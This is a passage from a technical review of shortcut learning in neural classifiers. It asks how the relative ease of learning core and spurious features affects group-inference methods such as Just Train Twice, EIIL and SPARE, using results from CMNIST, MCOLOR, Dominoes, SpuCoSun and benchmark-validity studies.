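When the shortcut agrees with the label 95% of the time, as in Waterbirds, its scale must be about 5% larger than the core feature's to cause errors after one step. At 60% agreement, it must be more than twice as large. If the scales are equal, the model classifies every example correctly after one step for any $\alpha$ below 100%, so the error set is empty.

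The mistakes are also temporary. Misclassified examples have the largest gradients, which raise the core weight and lower the shortcut weight. Because the core feature always matches the label in this model, enough training corrects every minority example. This is consistent with the results of Hermann and colleagues, whose linear networks showed little over-reliance on the shortcut once trained.

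Fazla and Hashemi state the condition for simplicity bias as $\beta^s(2\alpha-1)>\beta^c$. This corresponds to the linear model's condition for misclassifying the minority, although it looks like the condition on the weights. Their strengths $\beta^c$ and $\beta^s$ are coefficients in the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a small training step on one example changes the network's output on another. For the linear model this kernel is $\beta_c^2\,yy'+\beta_s^2\,aa'$, where $y'$ and $a'$ belong to the other example, so their $\beta^c$ and $\beta^s$ correspond to the squares $\beta_c^2$ and $\beta_s^2$.

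Their main theorem is consistent with this reading. When the condition holds, there is an early period in which every majority example has an expected loss below $\log 2$ (about 0.69, the loss of a model that outputs zero) and every minority example has an expected loss above it. Separating examples at that threshold during this period would recover the groups exactly. The theorem assumes that the kernel stays fixed during training, that the network splits into a core part and a shortcut part with no shared parameters, and that each feature is equally strong in every example. It does not establish how long the period lasts.

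A second version of their theory lets feature strengths vary between examples, so the loss on some minority examples can fall from the first step. This may happen with a photo of a waterbird on land if the bird is very clear and the background is faint. The photo would then be missing from an error set built early in training.

### Parity features

In the linear model, a feature is easy if its values are large. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) analyses features that differ in how much computation they require. The inputs are strings of $n$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$. The core feature $f_c$ is the parity (product) of $c$ of these numbers, and the shortcut $f_s$ is the parity of $s$ others. The remaining numbers are irrelevant. Flipping any one number in a parity flips the result, so a network gains nothing by finding only some of the numbers, and longer parities are much harder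 to learn. The label equals $f_c$, and the shortcut agrees with it on a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples, the same quantity as $\alpha$ above.

The argument begins with the gradient on the first training step. Each hidden unit in their two-layer network initially responds to something like a majority vote over the input. Let $\xi_k$ be the correlation between a majority vote of all $n$ numbers and the product of $k$ of them, which shrinks roughly as $n^{-(k-1)/2}$. For a suitable set of hidden units, the gradient on each relevant input differs from the gradient on an irrelevant one by

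$$\text{shortcut: }\ \big(\lambda-\tfrac12\big)\,|\xi_{s-1}-\xi_{s+1}|,\qquad \text{core: }\ \tfrac12\,|\xi_{c-1}-\xi_{c+1}|.$$

With $n=21$, $s=4$, $c=10$ and $\lambda=0.9$, the shortcut's gap, computed from the exact majority correlations, is about 16 times the core feature's. It stays larger for any $\lambda$ above 0.52. With $s=8$, the shortcut is only slightly simpler than the core feature, and $\lambda$ has to exceed 0.82 for the shortcut's gap to be larger.

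Once the network has learned the shortcut and nothing else, its best possible output is

$$h_s(x)=\log\!\Big(\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\Big)\,f_s(x).$$

At $\lambda=0.9$ this is $\pm2.2$, which means a 90% probability for the label that the shortcut indicates. A network in this state misclassifies exactly the minority examples.

Learning the core feature then slows down, because the network is already confident about most examples. An example's influence on the weights is proportional to the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. This is $1-\lambda$ for majority examples, which make up a fraction $\lambda$ of the data, and $\lambda$ for minority examples, which make up a fraction $1-\lambda$. The total is $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$, compared with $\tfrac12$ for a network that has learned nothing, so the gradient on the core feature shrinks by a factor of

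$$4\lambda(1-\lambda).$$

This factor is 0.64 at $\lambda=0.8$, 0.36 at 0.9, 0.19 at 0.95 and 0.04 at 0.99. A stronger correlation therefore lengthens the period in which the groups can be inferred from the model's mistakes, but leaves fewer minority examples to find. The same calculation holds for the linear model if the shortcut's scale is so large that the model fits the shortcut before the core weight has changed.

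Not every step of this argument has a proof.

| Step | What Qiu and colleagues prove | What they assume or leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient gap at the start | The formulas above | Two layers, a special random initialisation and unlimited data |
| Learning the shortcut | Training succeeds with a number of examples and steps that grows as a power of $n$ set by $s$ | Layer-by-layer training, in which the hidden layer takes one step and then stays fixed, and $c$ much larger than $s$ |
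| Shortcut-only output | This output is optimal for a model that sees only the shortcut | That an ordinary network settles there |
| Slower core learning | The factor $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$ | That the network splits into a part that has finished learning the shortcut and a remainder with output near zero |
| The whole training run | Nothing | They leave it to future work |

Qiu and colleagues trained a network of 100 hidden units on parities with $s=4$, $c=10$ and $\lambda=0.9$, and it followed the shortcut completely before it learned the core feature. The time it took to learn the core feature changed little until $\lambda$ reached about 0.8 and then rose sharply, but even at 0.99 the network eventually learned it. These networks trained on fresh examples throughout, so they could not memorise minority examples. The two learning phases overlapped on other data the team built, where the features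 were closer in difficulty.

### How the order can change

These theories describe a tendency of particular networks on particular data, and researchers can change it. Teney and colleagues replaced the ReLU with a learned activation function, the curve that each unit applies to its input. They represented the curve as about 50 points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained an ordinary network with the curve fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the curve to improve accuracy on validation images. They learned two curves using the joined images of digits and photographs, in which both halves predicted the training label. For one curve, only the digits were informative in the validation images, and for the other, only the photographs were.

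Each curve steered new networks towards the half of the image it had been tuned for, even though the training images were the same. The photograph curve did not eliminate the bias towards digits. Networks that used it were less accurate on photographs than a network trained without the competing digits, and with enough training they went back to relying mainly on the digits. The outer loop also needed validation images in which only one half was informative, so somebody had to know which half mattered.

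The order therefore depends partly on the architecture, but this may matter less for ordinary image classifiers. On four standard image datasets, Teney and colleagues found that learned activation functions barely improved on the ReLU, and that those which started out as ReLUs ended up close to the smooth variants already in common use. An identification model built from standard parts will probably have the usual bias. The assumption has less support on tabular data, where Teney and colleagues found larger benefits from learned activation functions. ReLU networks often do worse than decision trees on such data because the right function has sharp jumps.

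The data can change the order as well. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) analyses learning speed with the neural tangent kernel and finds that a shortcut becomes more available as its correlation with the label rises, so predictivity and ease of learning are not independent. In an experiment with two constructed shortcut labels for Waterbirds, the network learned one faster than the true label and the other more slowly. The paper attributes this to the large number of landbirds, which itself acted as a shortcut. This is consistent with the many waterbirds on water in the error set of Liu and colleagues. In a dataset with several shortcuts, the network may learn one before the core feature and others after it, and an early error set would miss the later ones.

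Batch size, the number of examples used for each gradient step, may also affect whether a network learns the shortcut first. Li and colleagues treat the training examples as players in an evolutionary game, in which each example reinforces the part of the network that reduces its own loss. Their theory implies that a network first learns the features that explain the most variance. Under this theory, training on the full dataset at every step favours the shortcut in the long run, while small random batches favour the core feature. In their experiments on coloured digits, smaller batches reduced the reliance on colour, and adding random noise to the images increased it. The evidence so far comes from a simple dataset, but if the result holds more widely, an engineer who wants a biased identification model should avoid very small batches.

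Li and colleagues analyze only shortcuts that emerge early in training, so their analysis cannot show that shortcuts generally emerge early. They also assume that the network has separate parts for the core feature and the shortcut. Fazla and Hashemi make the same assumption, as do Qiu and colleagues in explaining the slowdown, so the agreement between the three theories is weaker evidence than it looks. Qiu and colleagues did find some support for this separation in image networks, where few of the units that mattered for reading out the core feature also mattered for the shortcut, but they think proving it would be difficult.

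## What happens when the core feature is easier to learn than the shortcut?

If a network learns the core feature before the shortcut, ordinary training usually produces a good classifier, and group inference can produce a worse one. The identification model's mistakes are then unusual or mislabelled examples from every group, and a method that treats them as a minority group makes the final model rely less on the core feature.

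### Varying the label noise in CMNIST

In the clearest demonstration, Creager and colleagues, who introduced EIIL, repeated their CMNIST experiment with label-flipping rates other than the standard 25%. Colour follows the flipped label, so it matches about 85% of the labels at any flipping rate, while shape becomes more predictive as fewer labels are flipped. The two are equally predictive when 15% of the labels are flipped.

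The experiment compared ERM, EIIL and invariant risk minimisation (IRM). IRM used the two environments that come with CMNIST, while EIIL inferred its own from an ERM reference model and then applied IRM to them.

| Labels flipped | More predictive feature in training | Outcome on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Above 20% | Colour (shortcut) | EIIL matches or beats IRM |
| 10% to 20% | Colour above 15%, shape below | EIIL beats ERM but not IRM |
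| Below 10% | Shape (core) | ERM does well and EIIL fails |

Creager and colleagues then replaced the ERM reference model with a hand-coded rule that predicts from colour alone. EIIL did well at every noise level with this rule, so its failure was due to what the ERM model had learned. The rule is useful only for diagnosis, because anyone who can write it already knows the shortcut.

The same dependence appeared in a regression problem. With hand-built reference models that mixed the core feature and the shortcut in different proportions, EIIL recovered the right solution only when the reference model relied heavily on the shortcut.

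### How the final model loses the core feature

In an example with 10,000 CMNIST training images and 5% label noise, shape matches the label in 95% of images and colour in 85%. Colour depends only on the label after noise is added, so shape and colour mismatch the label independently, which gives the counts below. The last two columns show where EIIL would put each image if its reference model used only colour or only shape. Environment 2 contains the images that the reference model gets wrong.

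| Images | Shape matches label | Colour matches label | Environment, colour reference | Environment, shape reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,075 | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 1,425 | yes | no | 2 | 1 |
| 425 | no | yes | 1 | 2 |
| 75 | no | no | 2 | 2 |

With the colour reference, colour matches every label in environment 1 and none in environment 2. Shape matches 95% of the labels in both (8,075 of 8,500 and 1,425 of 1,500), so it looks stable, as intended.

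With the shape reference, colour becomes the stable feature. It matches 85% of labels in both environments (8,075 of 9,500 and 425 of 500), while shape matches every label in environment 1 and none in environment 2. At this noise level an ERM reference model mostly uses shape, so EIIL produces something close to this split.

IRM then acts on the split. Let $R^e(\Phi)$ be the average loss of model $\Phi$ in environment $e$, let $w$ be a number that multiplies the model's scores, and let $\gamma$ set the strength of the penalty. IRM minimises

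$$\sum_e\Big(R^e(\Phi)+\gamma\,\big|D^e(\Phi)\big|\Big),\qquad D^e(\Phi)=\frac{\partial R^e(w\,\Phi)}{\partial w}\Big|_{w=1}.$$

The penalty is zero when rescaling the scores would not lower the loss in any environment. A model that uses shape cannot reach zero, because larger scores always lower the loss in environment 1, where shape is always right, and always raise it in environment 2, where shape is always wrong. A model that uses colour has zero penalty if it gives the label that the colour indicates a score of $\log(0.85/0.15)\approx1.7$, which is best in both environments. With a strong enough penalty, IRM therefore discards shape and keeps colour. Colour matches only 10% of the test labels, so the final model would score about 10%, while a shape classifier would score about 95%.

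Methods that reweight mistakes have the same problem. If the identification model in Just Train Twice learned only shape, it would misclassify the 500 images with flipped labels. With 19 copies of each, these would balance the 9,500 images whose shape matches the label, so shape would no longer predict the label, while colour would still match 85% of the labels. With 100 copies of each, the value Liu and colleagues chose for Waterbirds, shape would contradict the label in 84% of the weighted data, and the final model might learn to associate each shape with the wrong label.

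That last outcome is plausible, because Creager and colleagues saw its mirror image. On standard CMNIST, Learning from Failure with its default setting of $q=0.7$ scored 15.0% on the training images and 90.0% on the test images. A model that predicts from shape alone cannot exceed 75%. A classifier that always predicts the opposite of what colour suggests would get these scores, so the reweighting had overcorrected. The error produced a high test score because colour was the shortcut.

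### MCOLOR

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, built the MCOLOR dataset by swapping the roles of colour and shape in CMNIST. The label is the digit's colour, with 15% of labels flipped, and the shortcut is its shape. Shape matches the label 80% of the time in one part of the training data, 70% in the other and 10% at test. The table gives test accuracy on both datasets.

| Method | CMNIST (shape is core) | MCOLOR (colour is core) |
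|---|---|---|
| ERM on the core feature alone | 72.1% | 85.0% |
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| IRM with true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |

In the pooled training data of both datasets, colour matches the label 85% of the time and shape 75%. Lin and colleagues use the two datasets to argue that it is impossible to tell from training data alone which feature is core. Each method behaved nearly the same way on both datasets. ERM followed colour, and EIIL discarded colour in favour of shape. On MCOLOR, EIIL's accuracy was 74.0% on the training images and 17.8% on the test images, close to the 75% and 10% of a classifier that uses only shape.

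On MCOLOR, ERM scores about five points below a model trained on colour alone, so there is little to repair. EIIL lowers ERM's score by 62 points there and raises it by 53 on CMNIST. Averaged over the two datasets, EIIL scores 42.5% and ERM 47.3%, so an engineer who didn't know which dataset they had would do slightly better with ERM.

Learning from Failure harmed performance much less on MCOLOR, but this doesn't show that it is robust. In Lin and colleagues' runs, it mostly followed colour on both datasets, which is also why it failed to help on CMNIST.

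In their simulated data, the harm depends on the gap between the features. The core feature matches the label at a fixed rate, while the shortcut's rate differs between the first and second halves of a time period. Each score below is the lowest accuracy over four test sets, in which the shortcut matches the label 99.9%, 80%, 20% and 10% of the time.

| Core matches label | Shortcut matches label, average | ERM | EIIL |
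|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 57.3% | 16.8% |
| 90% | 90% | 42.0% | 46.7% |
| 80% | 85% | 25.8% | 49.2% |
| 90% | 95% | 23.4% | 53.8% |
| 80% | 90% | 15.1% | 56.4% |
| 80% | 95% | 7.6% | 59.4% |

EIIL's score rises and ERM's falls as the shortcut becomes more predictive relative to the core feature. EIIL does worse than ERM only in the row where the core feature is clearly the better predictor. The averages don't account for some random noise in the shortcut's values, so the shortcut is slightly less predictive than listed.

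Results on real data are mixed. Lin and colleagues trained models to predict the prices of houses built up to 1950 and tested them on newer houses. EIIL's average squared error was 0.96, compared with 0.48 for ERM. Its training error was also much higher, so it may simply have fitted badly. On satellite images of land cover, tested on a continent absent from training, EIIL beat ERM by 64.8% to 58.3%. Lin and colleagues suspect that EIIL's reference model had learned the shortcut there, but warn that nothing guarantees this.

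As a safeguard, Creager and colleagues suggest collecting validation data with the kind of shift expected in use and running EIIL only with a reference model whose accuracy falls sharply on that data. On MCOLOR, this check would have shown that ERM needed little improvement.

### Changing ease of learning alone

The CMNIST, MCOLOR and simulated experiments all vary or swap the features' predictivity, so they do not isolate ease of learning. Colour is probably easier to learn than shape at every noise level, since the network of Li and colleagues learned the colour of digits almost immediately. Creager and colleagues trained their CMNIST reference model for 1,000 steps, as long as the final model, which may have been long enough for it to switch from colour to shape when shape predicted better. A reference model stopped earlier might still have relied on colour, in which case EIIL could have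 worked at low noise. In MCOLOR, colour is both easier to learn and more predictive, so we cannot tell from the result which of the two matters.

A better design keeps both features equally predictive and changes only their difficulty. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) did this in *Beyond Distribution Shift* with "Dominoes", images made by stacking two pictures. The bottom picture is the core feature, the top one is the shortcut, and each predicts the training label perfectly. They trained an 18-layer image network on six such datasets, then measured accuracy with the top half of the images blacked out.

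Murali and colleagues measured difficulty by the mean **prediction depth** over a dataset. At each layer of a trained network, a simple classifier labels an input by comparing its internal features with those of training examples. The prediction depth is the earliest layer after which this label stops changing, so easy inputs have a low depth.

| Top half (shortcut) and its depth | Bottom half (core) and its depth | Accuracy with the top half black |
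|---|---|---|
| Aeroplanes and cars, 6.8 | Coats and dresses, 3.9 | 98.95% |
| Digits, 2.2 | Coats and dresses, 3.9 | 50.8% |
| Aeroplanes and cars, 6.8 | Japanese characters, 5.0 | 98.3% |
| Digits, 2.2 | Japanese characters, 5.0 | 50.5% |
| Aeroplanes and cars, 6.8 | Digits, 2.2 | 99.5% |
| Japanese characters, one class with a white patch, 1.1 | Digits, 2.2 | 68.8% |

When the shortcut was harder than the core feature, the network could classify almost perfectly from the core feature alone. When the shortcut was easier, accuracy fell to about chance in two of the three cases. The third averaged 68.8% but varied by about 20 points between runs. Because every dataset has two classes and perfectly predictive features, difficulty is the most likely explanation. Nam and colleagues' networks, which named colours and ignored digits, also support this explanation.

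Murali and colleagues did not test group inference, and Dominoes have no minority images. But suppose a few percent of the images had a mismatched top half. A network that had learned an easy, perfectly predictive core feature would still classify those images correctly, so the error set would be empty and Just Train Twice would reduce to ordinary training. EIIL would have no basis for a split either. When the loss on every example falls as $w$ rises, all the $g_i$ in its objective have the same sign, so the objective equals $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i|g_i|$ for any $q_i$ and every split scores the same. An easy core feature therefore makes these methods useless on clean data, and they become harmful when some labels contradict the core feature, as some usually do in large datasets.

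Fazla and Hashemi's theorem applies only when the shortcut is the stronger feature, so it doesn't guarantee that loss will separate the groups when the core feature is stronger.

How easy a shortcut is to learn also depends on the network's architecture. Murali and colleagues describe a task of classifying digits as odd or even, with a white patch in the bottom left corner of images from one class and the bottom right corner of images from the other. A fully connected network learns the patch's position. A network that processes patches of the image separately and pools the results cannot detect position, so the shortcut does not affect it. An identification model with a different architecture from the final model could therefore flag a shortcut that the final model would never use, or miss one that it would use.

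They also propose watching prediction depth during training as a warning sign. In a network trained to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, many images already had a very low depth after one pass over the data. Heat maps showed that the early layers were responding to chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition. The network's AUC was 0.94 when the sick patients had drains and 0.74 when they didn't. This check needs no group labels, but an easy core feature, such as the digits, also gives a low depth. Someone therefore still has to judge how hard the real task should be. Low depth on collapsed lungs is suspicious because radiologists find them hard to spot.

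### Why common benchmarks rarely show the failure

Researchers tend to adopt a dataset for this problem because ERM fails on it. Where ERM already uses the core feature, a new method has little to improve. The benchmarks therefore overrepresent cases in which the shortcut is easier or more predictive, and a method's average result on them is weak evidence of how it will perform on a dataset chosen for other reasons.

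In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) made this selection explicit. They had noticed that published rankings disagree, to the point that the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, an image dataset with contexts such as grass or water. They proposed three criteria for a valid benchmark:

- *ERM Failure*: a model trained by ERM does much better on some groups than on others. They measure this as the standard deviation of accuracy across groups.
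- *Discriminative Power*: different methods get different worst-group accuracies. This is the standard deviation across 22 methods.
- *Convergent Validity*: the benchmark ranks methods much as similar benchmarks do.

To decide which benchmarks are similar, they trained one model by ERM ($M_{ERM}$) and another with each example weighted by the inverse of its group's size ($M_{RW}$). They then compared how well the two explain the labels $Y$ of the worst test group, given its inputs $X$:

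$$K=\log\frac{P(Y\mid X,M_{RW})}{P(Y\mid X,M_{ERM})}.$$

A large $K$ means that discouraging the shortcut helps a great deal. If ERM already relies on the core feature, $K$ should be near zero, although a task that is hard for other reasons can also give a low value. $K$ fell when Bell and colleagues added noise to the backgrounds in Waterbirds and rose when they added it to the birds. Neither change affects how often bird and background agree, so this is further evidence that ease of learning matters separately from predictivity.

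| Benchmark | $K$ | ERM Failure | Discriminative Power | Convergent Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| CMNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors) | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
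| ImageNetBG (objects and backgrounds) | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

Bell and colleagues conclude that ImageNetBG meets none of the criteria, and that MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail Convergent Validity. The cut-offs are a matter of judgement, since MetaShift and Animals vs. Plants have almost the same Discriminative Power, and it is not much higher than ImageNetBG's.

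Bell and colleagues built Animals vs. Plants so that the shortcut would be harder to learn than the core feature. The task is to tell animals from plants, the supposed shortcut is whether the photograph comes from Asia or Europe, and the group sizes are copied from Waterbirds. A linear classifier on a pretrained network's features could not identify the region better than chance, but it separated animals from plants well. The best method reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.75%. Accuracy under ERM still varied by 6.5 points across groups, perhaps because of the small groups and uneven classes. A gap between groups is therefore by itself weak evidence that a model is using the shortcut.

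Requiring ERM to fail makes sense for ranking methods that repair ERM. Bell and colleagues motivate the requirement partly with *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which tested nine algorithms on seven datasets and found that carefully tuned ERM matched the best of them. But the requirement also removes the datasets on which a repair could do harm. Bell and colleagues advise practitioners to compute $K$ for their own data and use the best method from the benchmark with the closest value. This did better than averaging over all benchmarks for six of eight datasets. But computing $K$ requires group labels, so someone who needs to infer groups cannot follow this advice.

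A related dispute continues over benchmarks that test models on data from new settings. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, attribute ERM's frequent top scores on these benchmarks to test sets that lack harmful changes in the shortcut. If so, those scores are not evidence that ERM learned the core feature. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, add that a good average can hide subsets of examples on which the shortcut does harm. An engineer would need to look for such subsets before leaving an ERM model alone.

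No benchmark from 2025 or 2026 seems to test group inference when the core feature is easier to learn than the shortcut. One would be easy to make from Dominoes images with a photograph on top and a digit below. The digit would be the core feature and the photograph the shortcut, with a few percent of the photographs mismatched and a few percent of the labels flipped. The experimenter could then swap the two roles and measure how much of each method's gain in one version disappears in the other.

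## What happens when the shortcut is only slightly easier than the core feature?

When the shortcut is only slightly easier to learn than the core feature, ERM still relies on it and does badly on minority groups. But the identification model starts learning the core feature at almost the same time, so its mistakes never consist of just the minority examples. Its mistakes are therefore only a rough guide to which examples belong to minority groups.

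### Staircase functions

Qiu and colleagues built artificial data with this property by changing one part of their parity experiments. A parity has to be learned all at once, but a **staircase function** can be learned a piece at a time. It takes $d$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$, and adds up a series of products:

$$x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3+\dots+x_1x_2\cdots x_d.$$

The function equals $+1$ if the sum is zero or more and $-1$ otherwise. For the numbers $-1,-1,+1$, the products are $-1,+1,+1$ and the sum is 1, so the function equals $+1$.

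Each product is equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$ and is independent of the others, so the function is a majority vote among $d$ products. The first product is a single number, and each later one includes one more number than the product before it. A network can therefore learn the products one at a time and improve with each. With $d=14$, a network that has found the first seven products gives the right answer 75% of the time. The time needed to learn a staircase grows polynomially with $d$, compared with exponentially for a parity.

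In the main demonstration, the core feature is a staircase of degree 14, and the shortcut is a staircase of degree 7 on different input numbers. The two agree on 90% of the examples ($\lambda=0.9$). Although the shortcut is clearly simpler, the network learns both features at the same time.

The reason shows up in the first step of each staircase. The average of $x_1y$, where $y$ is the label, measures how useful the first number is by itself. Qiu and colleagues' formulas give

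$$\text{shortcut: }\ (2\lambda-1)\,\frac{\binom{6}{3}}{2^{6}}=0.8\times0.31=0.25,\qquad \text{core: }\ \frac{\binom{13}{6}}{2^{13}}=0.21.$$

The shortcut's first number agrees with the label in 62.5% of the examples, and the core feature's first number agrees in 60.5%. A network trained from scratch has two almost equally useful clues and follows both. In the parity data, by contrast, the shortcut's signal was far stronger from the start.

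With a shortcut of degree 10, the core feature is slightly more predictive than the shortcut at the start. The shortcut's first number agrees with the label in about 59% of examples, compared with 60% for the core feature. The shortcut is still easier overall because it has fewer steps, but the network has no early phase in which only the shortcut is worth learning.

Qiu and colleagues found that even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature slowed the learning of the core feature, and that this led to a worse final model when training examples were limited. The harm shrank as the shortcut became harder to learn, at least in their tests on stacked images.

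### Scoring the inferred groups

To check whether group inference finds the minority examples, Qiu and colleagues compared the set $A$ that a method places in the minority with the true minority set $B$. They used two scores:

$$\text{Jaccard}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},\qquad \text{containment}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A|}.$$

Containment is another name for the precision of the error set. The Jaccard score also falls when the method misses minority examples, and it reaches 1 only if the two sets are identical. If minority examples make up a share $m$ of the data, and the identification model misclassifies a share $p$ of them and a share $q$ of the majority, the error set has

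$$\text{Jaccard}=\frac{m\,p}{m+(1-m)\,q}.$$

With $m=5\%$, misclassifying one in twenty majority examples cuts the score to about 0.51, even if the error set contains every minority example. An identification model that has learned half of each feature misclassifies many majority examples.

Qiu and colleagues applied Just Train Twice and SPARE, which clusters the network's outputs, to several datasets. They paused the identification model after every epoch to infer the groups, so a badly chosen stopping point cannot explain a low score. On the parity data, where the network followed the shortcut before it learned anything else, both methods found the minority examples. They did much worse on two harder datasets:

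- The *hard staircase* has a shortcut of degree 10, a core feature of degree 14, $\lambda=0.9$ and 60,000 examples.
- The *hard domino* stacks two photographs from CIFAR-10. The core feature is whether one shows a cat or a dog, and the shortcut is whether the other shows a truck or a car. The two match in 95% of the images.

On both datasets, the Jaccard score stayed below 0.5 at every epoch. Qiu and colleagues then trained a second model with the best inferred groups upsampled. Its worst-group accuracy was 42% on the staircase and 53% on the dominoes, which they report as no improvement. Both tasks have two classes, so these accuracies are near or below chance.

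A Jaccard score below 0.5 does not by itself mean that a method will fail. Liu and colleagues' error set on Waterbirds scores only about 0.31, yet Just Train Twice still did well there, probably in part because it upweighted the rarer label. The staircase and domino data have roughly balanced classes, so they are a fairer test of the inferred groups because the method could not benefit in this way.

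The networks in these experiments had learned a good deal about the core feature. When Qiu and colleagues kept the network's internal features and retrained only its last layer on group-balanced data, accuracy averaged over the groups was about 81% on the staircase and 78% on the dominoes. But this retraining needs group labels, which group inference was supposed to supply.

When the examples were ranked by loss instead of checked for mistakes, those from the minority tended to come near the top, so the loss carried some information about group membership. But the test selected exactly as many examples as the true minority contains, and an engineer without group labels would not know that number.

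It is unclear how often real data behave like the staircase. Qiu and colleagues argue that staircase learning curves resemble those of real datasets more closely than parity curves do, and that common benchmarks are biased towards very simple shortcuts. They also describe the training dynamics on real datasets as varied and not fully understood.

### One type of object or three

Joshi and colleagues came closest to a controlled test on realistic images. Their SpuCoSun dataset reverses the roles in Waterbirds, so the background is the core feature and an object in front of it is the shortcut. The four classes are recreational, residential, cultural and infrastructure scenes from an existing collection of photographs. The team generated the objects with a text-to-image model, cut them out and pasted them into the middle of the scenes.

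The four classes are paired with sports equipment, fruit and vegetables, baked goods, and containers, respectively. Combining the four classes with the four object categories gives 16 groups. In each class, 98.5% of the training images show the paired category, and each of the three minority groups has 0.5%. The paper's text lists 28,092 training images per class, but a table lists 28,092 in total, so each minority group has either about 140 images or about 35.

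The dataset comes in two versions that differ only in how varied the objects are. In the fast version, each category has one type of object, so sports equipment is always a golf ball. In the slow version, each category has three types, so sports equipment may be a basketball, a golf ball or a tennis ball. The network learns the more varied shortcut later, but still before it learns the scene. The table gives worst-group accuracy after tuning on group-labelled validation data.

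| Method | Slow version (three object types) | Fast version (one object type) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 29.3% | 21.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 55.8% | 63.5% |
| SPARE | 62.2% | 66.3% |
| EIIL | 65.9% | 64.4% |
| Group balancing with true groups | 69.9% | 64.4% |

These figures come from the fifth version of the 2023 paper, which dates from May 2024 or later because it cites proceedings published that month.

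The slower shortcut hurt ERM less, but two of the three group inference methods corrected less of the harm. Just Train Twice scored 7.7 points lower on the slow version than on the fast one, and SPARE scored 4.1 points lower. Just Train Twice was within a point of group balancing on the fast version but 14 points behind it on the slow one. Joshi and colleagues also checked the inferred groups and found that the methods placed a larger share of the minority examples in the majority when the shortcut was slow. They attribute this to the identification model already relying partly on the core feature early in training, so that it classifies some minority images correctly.

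EIIL does not follow this pattern. It scored 1.5 points higher on the slow version, a difference smaller than the spread between its runs. Joshi and colleagues describe it as falling far behind methods with known groups on the slow version, but the method they compare it with, progressive data expansion, scored 67.6%, only 1.7 points more. Group DRO may be a better comparison, because EIIL passes its inferred groups to that algorithm. With true groups, Group DRO scored 65.5% on the slow version and 64.7% on the fast one, almost the same as EIIL on both. The errors in EIIL's groups therefore seem not to have lowered its scores here, though it is unclear why.

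Group balancing also left little room for improvement on the slow version. When Joshi and colleagues blacked out the middle of every image, so that no object could mislead the network, accuracy on the worst group was still only 71.3%.

The pattern also depends on the network. The table is for a 50-layer convolutional network pretrained on images and captions, with only its final layer trained on SpuCoSun. An appendix reports some of the same experiments with a vision transformer pretrained in the same way. There, SPARE scored 86.1% on the slow version and 84.7% on the fast one, while EIIL scored 83.1% and 86.7%. SPARE no longer suffered from the slow shortcut, and EIIL, which hadn't suffered before, now did a little worse with it. Both beat group balancing with true groups, which scored 77.7% and 78.9%. The appendix does not include Just Train Twice, so the clearest evidence that slow shortcuts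 hurt group inference on realistic images comes from one method on one network.

### Shortcuts that only some examples carry

A shortcut can also be weak because most examples don't have it. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, trained a network to tell men from women in CelebA photographs. In the training set, 10% of the men and none of the women wore glasses. Even this weak shortcut significantly lowered the network's accuracy on women with glasses.

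They then tried to find the photographs of people wearing glasses from the training accuracy of a heavily regularised model after one and two epochs, much as Just Train Twice does. This separated examples with the shortcut from those without it on the usual hair colour task, but not on the glasses task, even when half of the men wore glasses.

Part of the difficulty is that no training example contradicts the shortcut. Upweighting the men without glasses might dilute it, but the training set has no women with glasses to upweight. Because the experiment combines a weak shortcut with an empty minority group, the result cannot be attributed to the shortcut's weakness alone.

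In a second, more controlled experiment, Mulchandani and Kim drew a line through the centre of some training images in one CIFAR-10 class, then added the same line to all the test images of another class. When the line was strong, the network assigned 58.0% of those test images to the first class, and nearly all of the training images with a line were in the easier half of the data. When the line was only slightly stronger than the core feature, the network assigned 13.8% to the first class, and the training images with a line were spread evenly from the easiest to the hardest. The weaker line still caused errors, but an example's difficulty did not indicate whether it had the shortcut.

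They also varied which images received the line. They first trained a network on the unmodified images and used its error on each image early in training to measure how hard the core feature was to learn. Then they drew the line on only 100 images, 2% of the class.

When the line was on the 100 easiest images, the network relied on it only during the first half of training and misclassified few test images at the end. When the line was on the 100 hardest images, the network's reliance on it stayed level or grew in the second half of training, and by the end the network misclassified almost all of the test images with a line. This network could not easily recognise the object, so it kept using the line to reduce its loss. The first network fits the shortcut-first assumption well but needed no repair, so learning a shortcut early does not always harm the final network.

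This result led Mulchandani and Kim to do almost the opposite of Just Train Twice. They delete a small share of the hardest examples in each class, reasoning that the few hard examples with the shortcut cause most of the reliance on it. The method needs no group labels, and they did no tuning. It improved accuracy on women with glasses. It also reduced confusion between skis and dog sleds in Hard ImageNet, a 15-class dataset in which both objects tend to appear with snow, trees and people.

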